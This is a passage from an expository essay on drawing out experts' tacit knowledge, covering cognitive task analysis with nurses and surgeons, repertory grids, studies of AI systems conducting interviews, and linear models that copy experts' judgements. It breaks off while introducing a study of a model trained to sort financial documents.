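All this takes up to two hours. The answers are memories, sometimes quite old ones, which are the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted least. The method reduces the risk of error by sticking to one event and asking mostly about what the expert saw, but an expert who knows how the event ended may still remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

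Analysts also use a shorter version, applied cognitive task analysis, which Laura Militello and Robert Hutton designed for people without training in psychology. Morozova and colleagues used it with four liver transplant surgeons in Edinburgh. They first asked each surgeon to break the operation into three to six steps and say which demanded the most thought. They then went through eight prompts about aspects of expertise, such as keeping sight of the big picture. For each aspect, they asked the surgeon to give an example, describe the cues they relied on, and explain why a novice would find it difficult.

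One surgeon said that throughout the operation he kept track of its difficulty, the time, the patient's condition and the quality of the new liver, whereas novices tend to concentrate on whichever part they are learning. The interviews also turned up some useful knowledge that is not really about surgery and that a textbook is unlikely to mention. For example, newly appointed surgeons may hesitate to ask for more senior assistants because they don't want a reputation for being demanding.

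### The nurses who spotted infection early

In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published the best-known study to use the critical decision method, on neonatal intensive care nurses. Premature babies can die quickly from sepsis, and laboratory tests take time to confirm it. Experienced nurses often suspected sepsis before tests confirmed it, but when asked how they knew, they tended to talk about intuition or say the baby just didn't look right.

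Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 nurses, who averaged 13 years in nursing and about eight in neonatal intensive care. The nurses first described, in as much detail as they could, incidents in which their judgement had made a difference to a baby. The interviewers then asked more specific questions about these incidents. In response, the nurses described more signs of sepsis, and more precise ones, than they had unprompted.

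The researchers compared the 70 cues the nurses had used with the medical and nursing literature of the time and found that 25 did not appear in it. Some were the opposite of what a nurse would expect from adult patients. Klein's later account of the study gives the example of irritability. Adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, but a premature baby may become less so. An experienced nurse would worry if a baby who normally cried when she was weighed didn't cry one day. The new cues went into training material for nurses starting in neonatal care.

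Klein also describes an experienced nurse who walked past a baby in another nurse's care and thought the baby looked wrong. The other nurse, who was still in training, had noticed that the baby was sleepy, that her temperature was falling and that a small puncture in her heel had kept bleeding. She had turned up the incubator's heat to deal with the temperature. She had noticed nearly all the signs she needed but had not connected them. The experienced nurse called a doctor, who started antibiotics, and a later test confirmed sepsis.

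A similar study two years later, Militello's (1995) *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, looked at necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel becomes infected and dies. Militello interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients, and five with one to three years' experience in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, and Militello then asked for a case where she had suspected it wrongly and one where she had missed it. Asking about errors was sensible, because people who describe only their successes make their hunches sound more reliable than they are.

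The textbooks of the time often listed the signs of the disease without distinguishing early ones from late ones, and concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses looked at the whole baby, and Militello could express much of what they did as three rules:

- If a baby has one or two early signs in the gut, such as a growing belly or hidden blood in the stool, watch for more of them and for signs of infection.
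- If there are at least two such signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, who can stop the feeds.
- If there is any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, get a doctor immediately.

A programmer could put these rules into software almost unchanged. However, one of the signs of infection on Militello's list is "look of the baby". The interviews showed that nurses use this sign and roughly when it matters, but not what it consists of. This knowledge may be somatic, like the radiologist's first glance at a mammogram, and more questions might not reveal it.

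Militello was surprised to find few differences between the more and less experienced nurses. She suggests that the less experienced group may have had too much experience, since all of them had been nursing for at least two years. If so, some of what looks like rare expertise is ordinary working knowledge that nobody has written down, and a project may not need the field's most eminent expert to get it.

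Both studies show which signs nurses remember using, but not how well those signs predict illness. Militello points out that all of the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay in intensive care, usually for harmless reasons. To find out how many false alarms her rules would cause, someone would have to apply them to the records of babies who stayed well. The results of such interviews are best treated as hypotheses to test, especially if a machine will apply them to every baby on the ward.

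### Getting experts to compare cases

Sometimes an expert can sort cases confidently without knowing what distinguishes them. The repertory grid helps because the interviewer asks for comparisons rather than reasons. The psychologist George Kelly invented the grid in the 1950s to study how people see the people in their lives, and builders of expert systems began using it in the 1980s.

Suppose a bank wants to know how one of its best lenders judges small businesses. The interviewer picks three of her past applications, from a bakery, a haulage firm and a dental practice, and asks which two are alike in some way that matters and how the third differs. She says that the baker and the haulier told her about their bad year before she asked, while the dentist left her to find it in the accounts. The interviewer asks her to pair them differently. She says the bakery and the dental practice have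 hundreds of customers, while the haulage firm depends on two. For the last pairing, she says the haulier and the dentist wanted to replace old equipment, while the baker wanted to open a second shop.

Each answer gives a contrast with two ends, and the lender then rates every case on it from 1 to 5.

| Contrast | Bakery | Haulage firm | Dental practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers bad news (1) or hides it (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
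| Many customers (1) or very few (5) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Replacing equipment (1) or expanding (5) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Her decision | Lent | Lent | Refused |

She lent to a firm with only two customers and to one that was expanding, so neither trait ruled a business out. The dental practice stands apart only in the first row, which suggests she cares a lot about whether owners are open with her, even if the bank's written criteria never mention it. Three cases can't establish this, so the interviewer adds more. If she turned down a printer with the same ratings as the bakery, she must be using something not yet in the grid, and the interviewer can ask her how the two differ.

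The grid can therefore reveal that something is missing, which an ordinary interview rarely does. But Nisbett and Wilson's warning still applies, because a contrast may be only a plausible afterthought. It may also be a prejudice. If the lender trusts owners who talk the way she does, she might describe them in the grid as "straightforward", and the bank would have to examine that word closely before using it.

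### Watching the work and explaining it back

Experts can't describe what they take for granted or what they do only with other people, so analysts also watch them work. The anthropologist Julian Orr spent time with the technicians who repaired Xerox's photocopiers and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Xerox gave the technicians manuals that set out which tests to run for each error code. They used the manuals, but many of the faults they met were not covered by the manuals' procedures.

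In one case the error codes did not match the way the machine kept crashing. The technician called in a specialist, who couldn't explain it either. They ran the machine again and again, and told each other about similar faults they had seen or heard of, until they had an explanation that fitted. Technicians also told stories like these over breakfast and lunch, which was how solutions to strange faults spread among them.

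If someone had asked these technicians in an office how they diagnosed a fault, they might well have described the procedure in the manual. Much of what they knew was spread across the group, so no single interview could have captured it. Xerox later built a database called Eureka, in which technicians wrote up their solutions and other technicians checked them. The database preserved many of their tips, although a written tip probably leaves out some of what a technician would learn by hearing the story and asking questions.

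Observation is slow. An observer can see what people do but not what they are thinking, so observation works best alongside interviews. The observer notes a moment when an expert paused or ignored the procedure, and asks about it soon afterwards, while the expert still remembers.

Teach-back checks what the interviewer has learned by any of these methods. The interviewer explains the task to the expert as if teaching a pupil, and the expert corrects the explanation until both accept it. An interviewer might tell a neonatal nurse that she calls the doctor when a baby's belly has grown. The nurse might answer that she would first check the baby's chart for a harmless explanation. Militello's experienced nurses did search the chart, a step that experts can easily leave out because it seems too obvious to mention.

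Most people find it easier to correct a mistake than to give a complete account from scratch. PUFF's engineers relied on this when they showed the physiologist which cases their program had got wrong. But a tired or polite expert may accept an explanation that is only roughly right, so a careful interviewer tests the explanation on difficult cases before moving on.

### How well the methods work

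Few studies compare the methods directly. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who thought aloud while making a decision generally gave more information, and more insight into the steps they took, than people who reported afterwards, as Ericsson and Simon would predict. But when Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and their colleagues compared several techniques in the 1980s, thinking aloud took longer than the others and produced less, while card sorting and other artificial-looking tasks did surprisingly well. Yates and Feldon add that researchers usually classify the methods by procedure and not by what they produce, so the methods are hard to compare and researchers can easily choose the wrong one.

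There is better evidence on whether the results are useful for training people. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined the results of earlier studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with other training. They found an average effect of about 0.87 standard deviations in favor of cognitive task analysis. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way did better than about 80 percent of those taught in other ways. This is a large effect for any kind of teaching, though it varied with the method and the setting.

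Some of this benefit may not come from the interviews. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe point out that in earlier studies the courses based on cognitive task analysis differed from the others in design as well as in the source of their content, and a well-organised course might do better whatever its source. Feldon and other colleagues addressed this in a 2010 experiment with biology undergraduates. Both groups watched video lessons in the same format, but only one group's lessons drew on cognitive task analysis with expert biologists. Those students wrote better discussion sections in their laboratory reports and were less likely to drop the course. The content does seem to matter, then, although the figure of 0.87 may overstate how much.

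Some of this training has reached hospitals. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a course at a children's hospital that used simulated cases to teach doctors to recognise sepsis. The cases were built from incidents that experienced staff had recounted in interviews. She reports that the course improved both recognition and patient outcomes. Software designers use the interviews too. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system for acute management* used two-hour critical decision interviews to compare how heart specialists and emergency doctors handle very sick children with heart defects. The differences showed what the emergency doctors needed from the software.

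These results are about people, who can fill gaps in what they are taught. A trainee surgeon who reads "don't push too hard" can also hold the instrument, watch the patient and ask a colleague. A program that works only from the written rule can't, so a description good enough for a training course may still leave out details the program needs.

### Time, memory and the analyst

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and they spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy alone. A hospital performs many procedures, and it would have to repeat some of the work whenever one changed.

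Partly because of the expense, studies normally use only three to five experts, and researchers often say that this is enough for one task. The cricothyrotomy study gives some reason to doubt this, since each expert still missed about a third of the list after prompting. Interviewing several people fills some of the gaps, but they should not all come from the same place. Morozova and colleagues found no contradictions among their four surgeons and suspected this was because they all worked at one hospital.

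The transplant surgeons also sometimes struggled to think of examples because, they said, cases in which their expertise had prevented a complication were not memorable. The critical decision method depends on memorable incidents, so it may miss the skill of an expert whose patients rarely have complications. Applied cognitive task analysis includes a simulated case to help with this, but Morozova and colleagues had to drop it because the surgeons didn't have time.

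The analyst also influences the result by choosing which answers to follow up and how to sort them. Militello tested this by having two people code a sample of her interviews independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was about 0.81 on which cues a nurse had noticed but only about 0.50 on what the nurse had done. In the colonoscopy study, a single analyst did all the work, so there was no second analysis to compare. An analyst who already has a theory of the task can also lead an expert into confirming it, and the expert may sincerely believe the result.

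Sullivan and colleagues spent much of their own time transcribing and coding the recordings, which is the time a software interviewer would be most likely to save.

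## Can an AI system conduct the interview?

A language model can conduct a whole interview, and in several tests it did so about as well as people with some training. It mostly draws out knowledge that people can put into words when asked. It is much less clear whether it can draw out knowledge that they can't, because most of the tests could not have shown this.

### How an AI interviewer works

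The simplest design is one language model and a chat window. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) provides the code and prompt for such a system, which social scientists can use to interview people about careers, votes or almost anything else.

The prompt first gives the model a role (a professor who specialises in interviews) and a goal, such as finding out why somebody chose their profession. An outline then sets the opening question, the topics and a rough limit of 30 questions. General instructions, based on a sociology handbook, tell the model to ask one open question at a time and never to suggest an answer. It should ask about particular events, and if somebody can't answer a question, it should ask about it in another way. Much of this would be familiar to an analyst who uses the critical decision method.

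After each reply, the program sends the model the prompt and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next question. The model can therefore return to something the person mentioned twenty minutes earlier. In other designs, the model keeps a running summary of what it has learned and what is still missing. A summary takes less computation to process, but the model can't follow up on a detail that the summary leaves out.

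The interview also needs a stopping rule. The model outputs only the code "x7y8" when it has covered the outline or the person wants to stop. The program checks every output for this code, and when it finds the code it closes the chat and displays a closing message.

Designers can also build other human methods into these systems. *Expert Mind* (2026), for example, describes a system for the energy sector that uses both think-aloud sessions and interviews adapted from cognitive task analysis.

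### Asking experts about their own data

A table of figures leaves out much of what its owner knows, such as where the numbers came from and which are misleading. Designers who chart other people's data need this background and often guess it wrong. *Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that gets this background by questioning the expert.

The expert uploads a table, and a language model reads it and writes 30 questions. The screen shows ten questions at a time. At first, half come from the model and half from a standard list of questions about datasets, such as why the data was collected and who maintains it. The expert can answer a question, delete it, or ignore the questions and attach a note to any cell, row or column.

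Each new note or answer leads the model to write five more questions about it. The program then ranks the model's questions by a simple sum:

Score = originality + recency + importance

Each part runs from 1 to 5. Originality is high if a question differs from those the expert has already answered. Recency starts at 5 for a new question and drops by a point with each further note. Importance is the model's estimate of how much the answer would help an outsider understand the data. The ranking therefore favours following up on what the expert has just mentioned, unless an older question is much more important.

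The model also checks whether each answer addresses the question and whether it contradicts an earlier note. In one example, the model generated a question about how the International Monetary Fund had affected Argentina's position in a dataset. The expert wrote that the Fund generally forces the government into mass layoffs, and the model rejected this answer because it did not mention the dataset. The expert then added spending cuts and wrote that these measures had influenced Argentina's position. The model accepted this second answer, although the expert still hadn't explained whether Argentina's position went up or down, which a human interviewer who wanted to understand the data would probably have asked.

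Once the expert has answered two of the standard questions on each theme, the tool produces an overview of what they have covered and what is still missing. The tool has no stopping rule, so the expert decides when to finish.

Shin and colleagues compared the tool with a human interviewer in accounting, molecular biology, political science and computer security. In each field, one expert spent 45 minutes describing a dataset with the tool, and another with similar experience described the same dataset with a person's help. Both experts later rated all the notes for informativeness, from 1 (common knowledge) to 5 (known only to some specialists). Notes prompted by the human interviewer averaged 3.74, answers to the model's questions 3.11, and answers to the standard questions 2.22. Notes that experts wrote without help scored about 3.5, so only the human's questions improved on what experts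 volunteered.

The human interviewer tended to ask about terms and variables they didn't understand. The model more often asked for high-level analysis or related facts about the world. One accountant said its questions sounded as though it already knew some accounting. This may have been part of the problem, because a model already familiar with a term has no obvious reason to ask about it. The study included only eight experts and used models from 2024, but more knowledge won't necessarily make a model better at noticing what an outsider would find confusing.

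### Finding what a client has not mentioned

Most tests of AI interviewers come from software development, where analysts interview clients to find out what a new system should do. Clients leave things out, much as surgeons do when they teach. The field suits such tests because researchers can write down a client's wishes in advance and count how many the interviewer discovers.

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, conduct 33 interviews with students. Each student read a description of a hair salon or a group of ski resorts and played the client. One version of the chatbot had a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard" the client with questions, and the other had detailed guidelines. The version with the short prompt did slightly better at finding requirements. It drew out 61 percent of them in full and another 13 percent in part.

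The researchers compared the chatbot's interviews with 18 earlier ones by students trained to avoid common interviewing mistakes. The chatbot made about as many mistakes as the students did. However, the students were not professional analysts, and the comparison covered only mistakes, so there is no human score to compare with the chatbot's 74 percent.

In one transcript, a student playing the client was unsure how a customer would make a booking and asked the chatbot for help, so it wrote out the whole process. This does little harm in a role-play, but if a real expert hesitated in the same way, the chatbot might offer its own guess and the expert might agree out of politeness.

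Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *REQELICITGYM*, replaced the human client with a language model to test seven models as interviewers on 101 website projects. Each project starts with a vague request, such as a site for searching stocks and generating reports. The simulated client has a list of further requirements, about six on average, and reveals each one only if the interviewer asks about it. The interviewer can ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. To check the simulation, the researchers replayed 33 interviews with human clients and compared when the simulated and human clients disclosed information. Agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.73.

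DeepSeek V3.2 did best, finding 32 percent of the unstated requirements, while GPT-5.2 found 13 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8 percent. No model found more than about 1 percent of the requirements about visual style. Asking many questions was not enough to find most of the requirements, since GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 questions. Claude stopped after about six. Letting the models reason before each question helped them ask useful questions earlier but did not reliably increase the number of requirements they found.

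These scores are surprisingly low beside the 74 percent in the earlier study. The prompt accounts for part of the difference. In a second paper, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, ran several kinds of interviewer on the same 101 projects:

| Interviewer | Unstated requirements found | Those about visual style |
|---|---|---|
| Model with basic instructions | 13% | under 1% |
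| Korn and colleagues' short prompt | 39% | 9% |
| Prompt based on common interviewing mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| Model with a store of interviewing experience | 69% | 55% |

The store in the last row is a tree of things worth asking about. Its main branches are interaction, content and style. The interaction branch might include search, with individual points such as filters and sorting, each with a suggested question. A language model built most of the tree from descriptions of other websites. During an interview, the program picks the point that seems most relevant and uses the language model only to phrase the question. It reorders the remaining points after each reply and drops a branch if the client has no interest in it.

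Adding the tree to GPT-5.1 raised its score from 13 to 41 percent, and better ways of choosing and dropping questions raised it to 69 percent. With six other models, the full system scored between 55 and 68 percent. The large gain on visual style suggests that the models had mostly not asked about it before.

The test favoured the tree, though. Its three main branches are the same three categories that the benchmark uses for its hidden requirements, and the website descriptions came from the training half of the collection that supplied the test projects. Jin and colleagues kept the two halves separate, so the system had not seen the answers, but the tree gave it a good guide to what these clients tend to leave out. A human analyst with years of experience has a similar advantage. The method needs many written examples, which exist for websites but may not exist for the unwritten parts of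 nursing or lending.

The newest model in these tests came out in January 2026, and much stronger ones have followed. So the results are better evidence of what helps an AI interviewer than of how well the best one would do now.

### How sociologists rated the interviews

Unlike with simulated clients, there is often no list of what a real person knows. Geiecke and Jaravel therefore asked sociology PhD students to judge the interviewing itself. In the first round, the students graded 20 transcripts of AI-led text interviews on subjects such as career choice and climate change. On a scale where 1 is the worst human expert, 3 the average one and 5 the best, the AI interviewer averaged 2.95 and never got a 5.

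In the second round, the graders compared AI interviewers with four human ones, who were PhD students or recent graduates. The graders did not know whether an AI or a human had conducted each interview. They graded each transcript twice, once against what an expert could have achieved by text chat and once against what an expert could have achieved in person.

| Interviewer | Against an expert using text chat | Against an expert in person |
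|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the difference between the voice interviewer and the face-to-face human interviewers is too small to show which was better. But the AI interviewer was at least competitive with people trained for this work, and it used a model from the GPT-4o family that is now well out of date.

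An AI interviewer can also interview more people than human interviewers can. The researchers used one to interview 466 Americans about what makes life meaningful, and 422 French voters in the week before the 2024 legislative election. The Americans wrote well over twice as many words as people who answered in ordinary text boxes.

A good transcript can still be wrong. The graders could tell whether the interviewer had asked sensible questions, but not whether somebody had become an engineer for the reasons they gave. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could have fluently given an interviewer the wrong reasons for preferring the stockings on the right. There is some evidence that answers to AI interviewers can predict later choices. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which interviews about investing in shares predicted choices that participants made in a survey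 eight months later. A harder test is whether an interview reveals how a particular person will decide a particular case.

### Predicting people's decisions from an interview

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran this test with 46 adults. A language model interviewed each person for about an hour, asking ten open questions about subjects such as their values, their fears and how they handle conflict, and three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. It then wrote a summary.

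The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money fairly or what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling. GPT-5 read the interviews and tried to predict each person's answers. It was right 40.0 percent of the time with the full transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing whatever most other participants had chosen was right 40.7 percent of the time.

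The hour of interviewing had therefore added almost nothing. With only 46 people, the study can't rule out a small benefit, but a gain of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. Tailoring the follow-up questions to each person didn't help either. Among the 26 participants for whom the comparison was possible, the results were nearly the same with tailored follow-ups (40.2 percent) as with four fixed questions that everybody got (39.4 percent).

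To find out whether GPT-5 had missed clues in the transcripts or the clues weren't there, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85 percent, Claude found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's real answer over the alternatives. In about 4 percent, GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage, in another 4 percent it had failed to combine several, and in 7 percent it had found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion. In these last cases, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow rules and keep the peace when they had chosen something more pragmatic.

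Knowing a person's answer may change how an auditor judges the evidence, so Claude also read the transcripts without seeing the answers or predictions. It found something relevant to the dilemma about half the time, but usually just a general attitude. In 782 combinations of a person and a question, it found only nine explicit statements about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Where there was evidence, the option it supported matched the person's choice 35 percent of the time, less often than the majority's answer, which matched 48 percent of the time in the same cases.

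The transcripts did contain information about personality. When the model had two guesses at a person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular personality classification, adding the follow-up questions raised its success rate from 33 to 54 percent. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions.

Many participants may have had no such policies. Five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in two ways, and people took the same side both times in only 33 percent of cases. If people are this inconsistent, even a perfect interviewer might not have scored much above 40 percent. An experienced professional who has decided hundreds of similar cases is probably more consistent than a member of the public facing an invented dilemma, so the result may be too pessimistic for experts.

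The interview also asked people to describe themselves. Su and colleagues recommend using short scenarios that resemble the decisions of interest, and asking what the person did in the past rather than what their ideals are. For example, a bank that wanted to capture a lender's judgement would learn more by asking about loans she had refused than about her attitude to risk. Su and colleagues have not yet shown that this approach works. Their four fixed questions already asked about real events, such as a time when the person broke one of their own rules, and made no difference. The questions may need to be much more closely related to the decisions being studied.

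### Unsaid and unsayable knowledge

The simulated clients in the website tests were given their hidden requirements in writing, and the students who played salon owners had read theirs a few minutes earlier. In Collins's terms, all this knowledge was relational. A high score on such a test shows that an interviewer can draw out what people have left unsaid, but it doesn't show that the interviewer can draw out knowledge they are unable to put into words. For example, a neonatal nurse who can tell that a baby looks wrong but can't say why would give a chatbot the same answer she gives a colleague.

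A better test would use real experts whose skill shows in their results, such as radiologists reading mammograms. An AI system and a trained analyst would each interview some of them and write up what they learned. Researchers would then give the write-ups to novices, or to a program, and see which led to better decisions on new cases. This would credit an interviewer for any knowledge that improves decisions, including knowledge nobody had listed.

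AI interviewers could also use the human methods that rely less on explanation. The repertory grid seems to suit them because a program could take a lender through hundreds of her old applications, which would exhaust most analysts. Watching people work is harder for an AI. Korn and colleagues point out that a text interview misses hesitation, tone of voice and facial expression, which human interviewers often use to decide where to probe further. Cameras and voice models could capture some of these cues.

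The strongest argument for AI interviewers is that they can talk to many more people. The developers at Weave reached only five store managers, but a chatbot could have offered all of the roughly 180 managers an interview at a time that suited them. Interviewing more people would also help with omissions, because different people leave out different things. With the short prompt, every requirement in both of Korn and colleagues' scenarios came up in at least one interview, although no single interview could be relied on to cover them all. More interviews won't help with what everyone in a profession takes for granted.

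Software is also always available and never gets impatient. Ten minutes after a nurse called the doctor, a program on her phone could ask what she had noticed, when an analyst would rarely be there. It could also do much of the work that follows an interview. When Geiecke and Jaravel had a model mark which topics came up in each transcript, its decisions agreed with those of human coders almost as closely as the coders agreed with each other.

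People may also be more candid with a machine. Some of the French voters who preferred the AI interviewer said it didn't judge them, but the researchers did not measure whether they were more honest. The voters were also discussing politics with academics' software, and their jobs were not at risk. An employee whose company wants to record how they work has more reason to be careful, since the company may keep every word. An expert who worries about being replaced is unlikely to feel safer because the interviewer is an AI system.

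## Can a model learn a judgement from experts' decisions alone?

A developer can collect experts' past decisions and train a model to make the same ones, instead of interviewing the experts. Psychologists were doing this with simple formulas by the 1960s, and found that a formula fitted to an expert's decisions was often more accurate than the expert.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated the patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so the ratings could be checked against it.

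For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added the results. He chose the weights that brought the totals as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose them, so each formula modelled a psychologist's judgement rather than the illness.

He then correlated the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. A correlation is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The difference is small, but 86 percent of the formulas scored higher than the psychologist they were modelled on. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 percent still did.

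The formula can be more accurate than the psychologist it copies because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, and these random errors make the ratings less accurate. The formula keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and leaves out the errors. Averaging many people's judgements has the same effect. It worked better here, with the average of all 29 ratings scoring 0.35, but it requires 29 psychologists to rate every patient.

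### When the copy beats the expert

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps to explain when a formula will win. People usually can't observe what they want to judge, such as whether a borrower will repay, so they infer it from cues, such as the borrower's accounts. In the 1960s other psychologists turned this idea into mathematics by fitting two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the judge's verdict. The judge's accuracy is then:

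r = G·Rs·Re + C·√(1−Rs²)·√(1−Re²)

Every term is a correlation:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes.
- Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome. It is low if the cues say little about what will happen.
- Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's verdicts. It is high if the judge weighs the cues in the same simple way every time.
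- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if outcomes tend to be better than their formula predicts in the same cases where the judge is more favourable than the judge's own formula.

Replacing the judge with the formula makes Rs equal to 1, because the formula predicts its own outputs perfectly. The second term of the equation is then zero, so the formula's accuracy is G·Re.

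Suppose a bank's lender has G = 0.95, Rs = 0.8 and Re = 0.7. The first half of the equation is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.53. In the second half, the two square roots are 0.6 and about 0.71, so C is multiplied by about 0.43. The lender's accuracy is therefore about 0.57 if C is 0.1 and about 0.75 if C is 0.5. The model of the lender has an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, regardless of C. The lender is more accurate than the model only when C is above about 0.31.

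C reflects skill that a linear formula misses. The lender might worry about a firm with few customers only if the firm is borrowing to expand, and no fixed weight for the number of customers can express that. C also rises if the lender uses information missing from the records, such as the owner's manner on the telephone. A more flexible model could learn the rule about customers from enough decisions, but not how the owner's manner affects the lender's judgement.

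Psychologists in Goldberg's day believed that reading an MMPI profile depended on complicated patterns among the scores. If so, C should have been high, but it was typically 0.08 in his data. C was slightly higher (0.13) for the average of all 29 ratings. Averaging had also removed most of the inconsistency, so a formula fitted to the average had little left to improve. It scored 0.33, slightly below the average's own 0.35.

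Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers that covered 259 tasks of this kind, from weather forecasting to laboratory puzzles. (The journal version of 2008 covers 249.)

| Average | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy (r) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Match between the formulas (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability of the judge (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
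| Predictability of the outcome (Re) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Skill the formula misses (C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the model (G·Re) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Models of novices easily beat the novices, but models of experts were hardly better than the experts. The experts had a much higher C, as one would expect if long practice teaches people things that a weighted sum can't express. The experts were less accurate than the novices, but they faced harder tasks, so this doesn't mean they were worse judges.

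Only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts, so the contrast is uncertain. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which the judges could learn as they went, on the grounds that people in real jobs seldom get such help. They also found that models beat judges on average, but found no clear evidence that the judges' expertise made a difference.

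### How much the formulas had learned

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested whether models of judges had extracted and refined the experts' knowledge. He compared them with formulas that weighted the cues randomly or equally. He gave these formulas only the direction of each cue, for example that higher test scores should count in a student's favour.

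| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

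Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in all five studies. When we know whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, the exact weights make little difference. The models of the judges had therefore succeeded mainly because they were consistent, and they reflected little that was distinctive about how the judges weighted the cues.

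Dawes thought that experts' skill lay in choosing the cues and reading them. In his words, the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors looked at biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features did, so the doctors had seen what mattered but combined it badly.

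He knew of one published exception. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time, and models of their judgements were right 72 percent of the time. Some of the financial ratios in the data had a few extreme values, which can distort a linear formula. When Goldberg corrected for this, most of the models beat the officers they were based on. But predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right 80 percent of the time, so it isn't clear that either the officers or their models were worth copying.

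All these formulas needed somebody to turn the case into numbers first. That is easy with a questionnaire, but reading the case may be most of the skill when it is a biopsy, a contract or a news article. A formula that only adds up the numbers leaves the most tacit part of the work to the expert.

### Training on text

A language model can also do the reading. To fine-tune one, a developer needs documents labelled by experts, often several thousand. The model processes a document and assigns a probability to each possible label, and training penalises it for giving the expert's label a low probability. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If an expert marked an article "irrelevant", the penalty is about 1.6 when the model gives that label a probability of 0.2, and about 0.2 when it gives a probability of 0.8.

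The developer repeats this for all the documents, usually more than once, and then tests the model on documents left out of training. The model can learn combinations that a weighted sum would miss, and so capture some of the skill that C measures. But it has billions of adjustable numbers, where Goldberg's formulas had 11 weights, so it can also learn coincidental patterns in the training documents.

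### The Bridgewater study

Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, wanted to reduce the time its investors spend deciding what to read. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how researchers in the fund's AI laboratory trained a model to sort documents as the investors would.

Three of the six tasks were yes-or-no judgements: whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. Two were to find where the boilerplate begins, in documents and in emails. The last was to decide whether a research document consists only of recurring boilerplate or also includes one-off analysis and, if so, to find the page on which that analysis ends.

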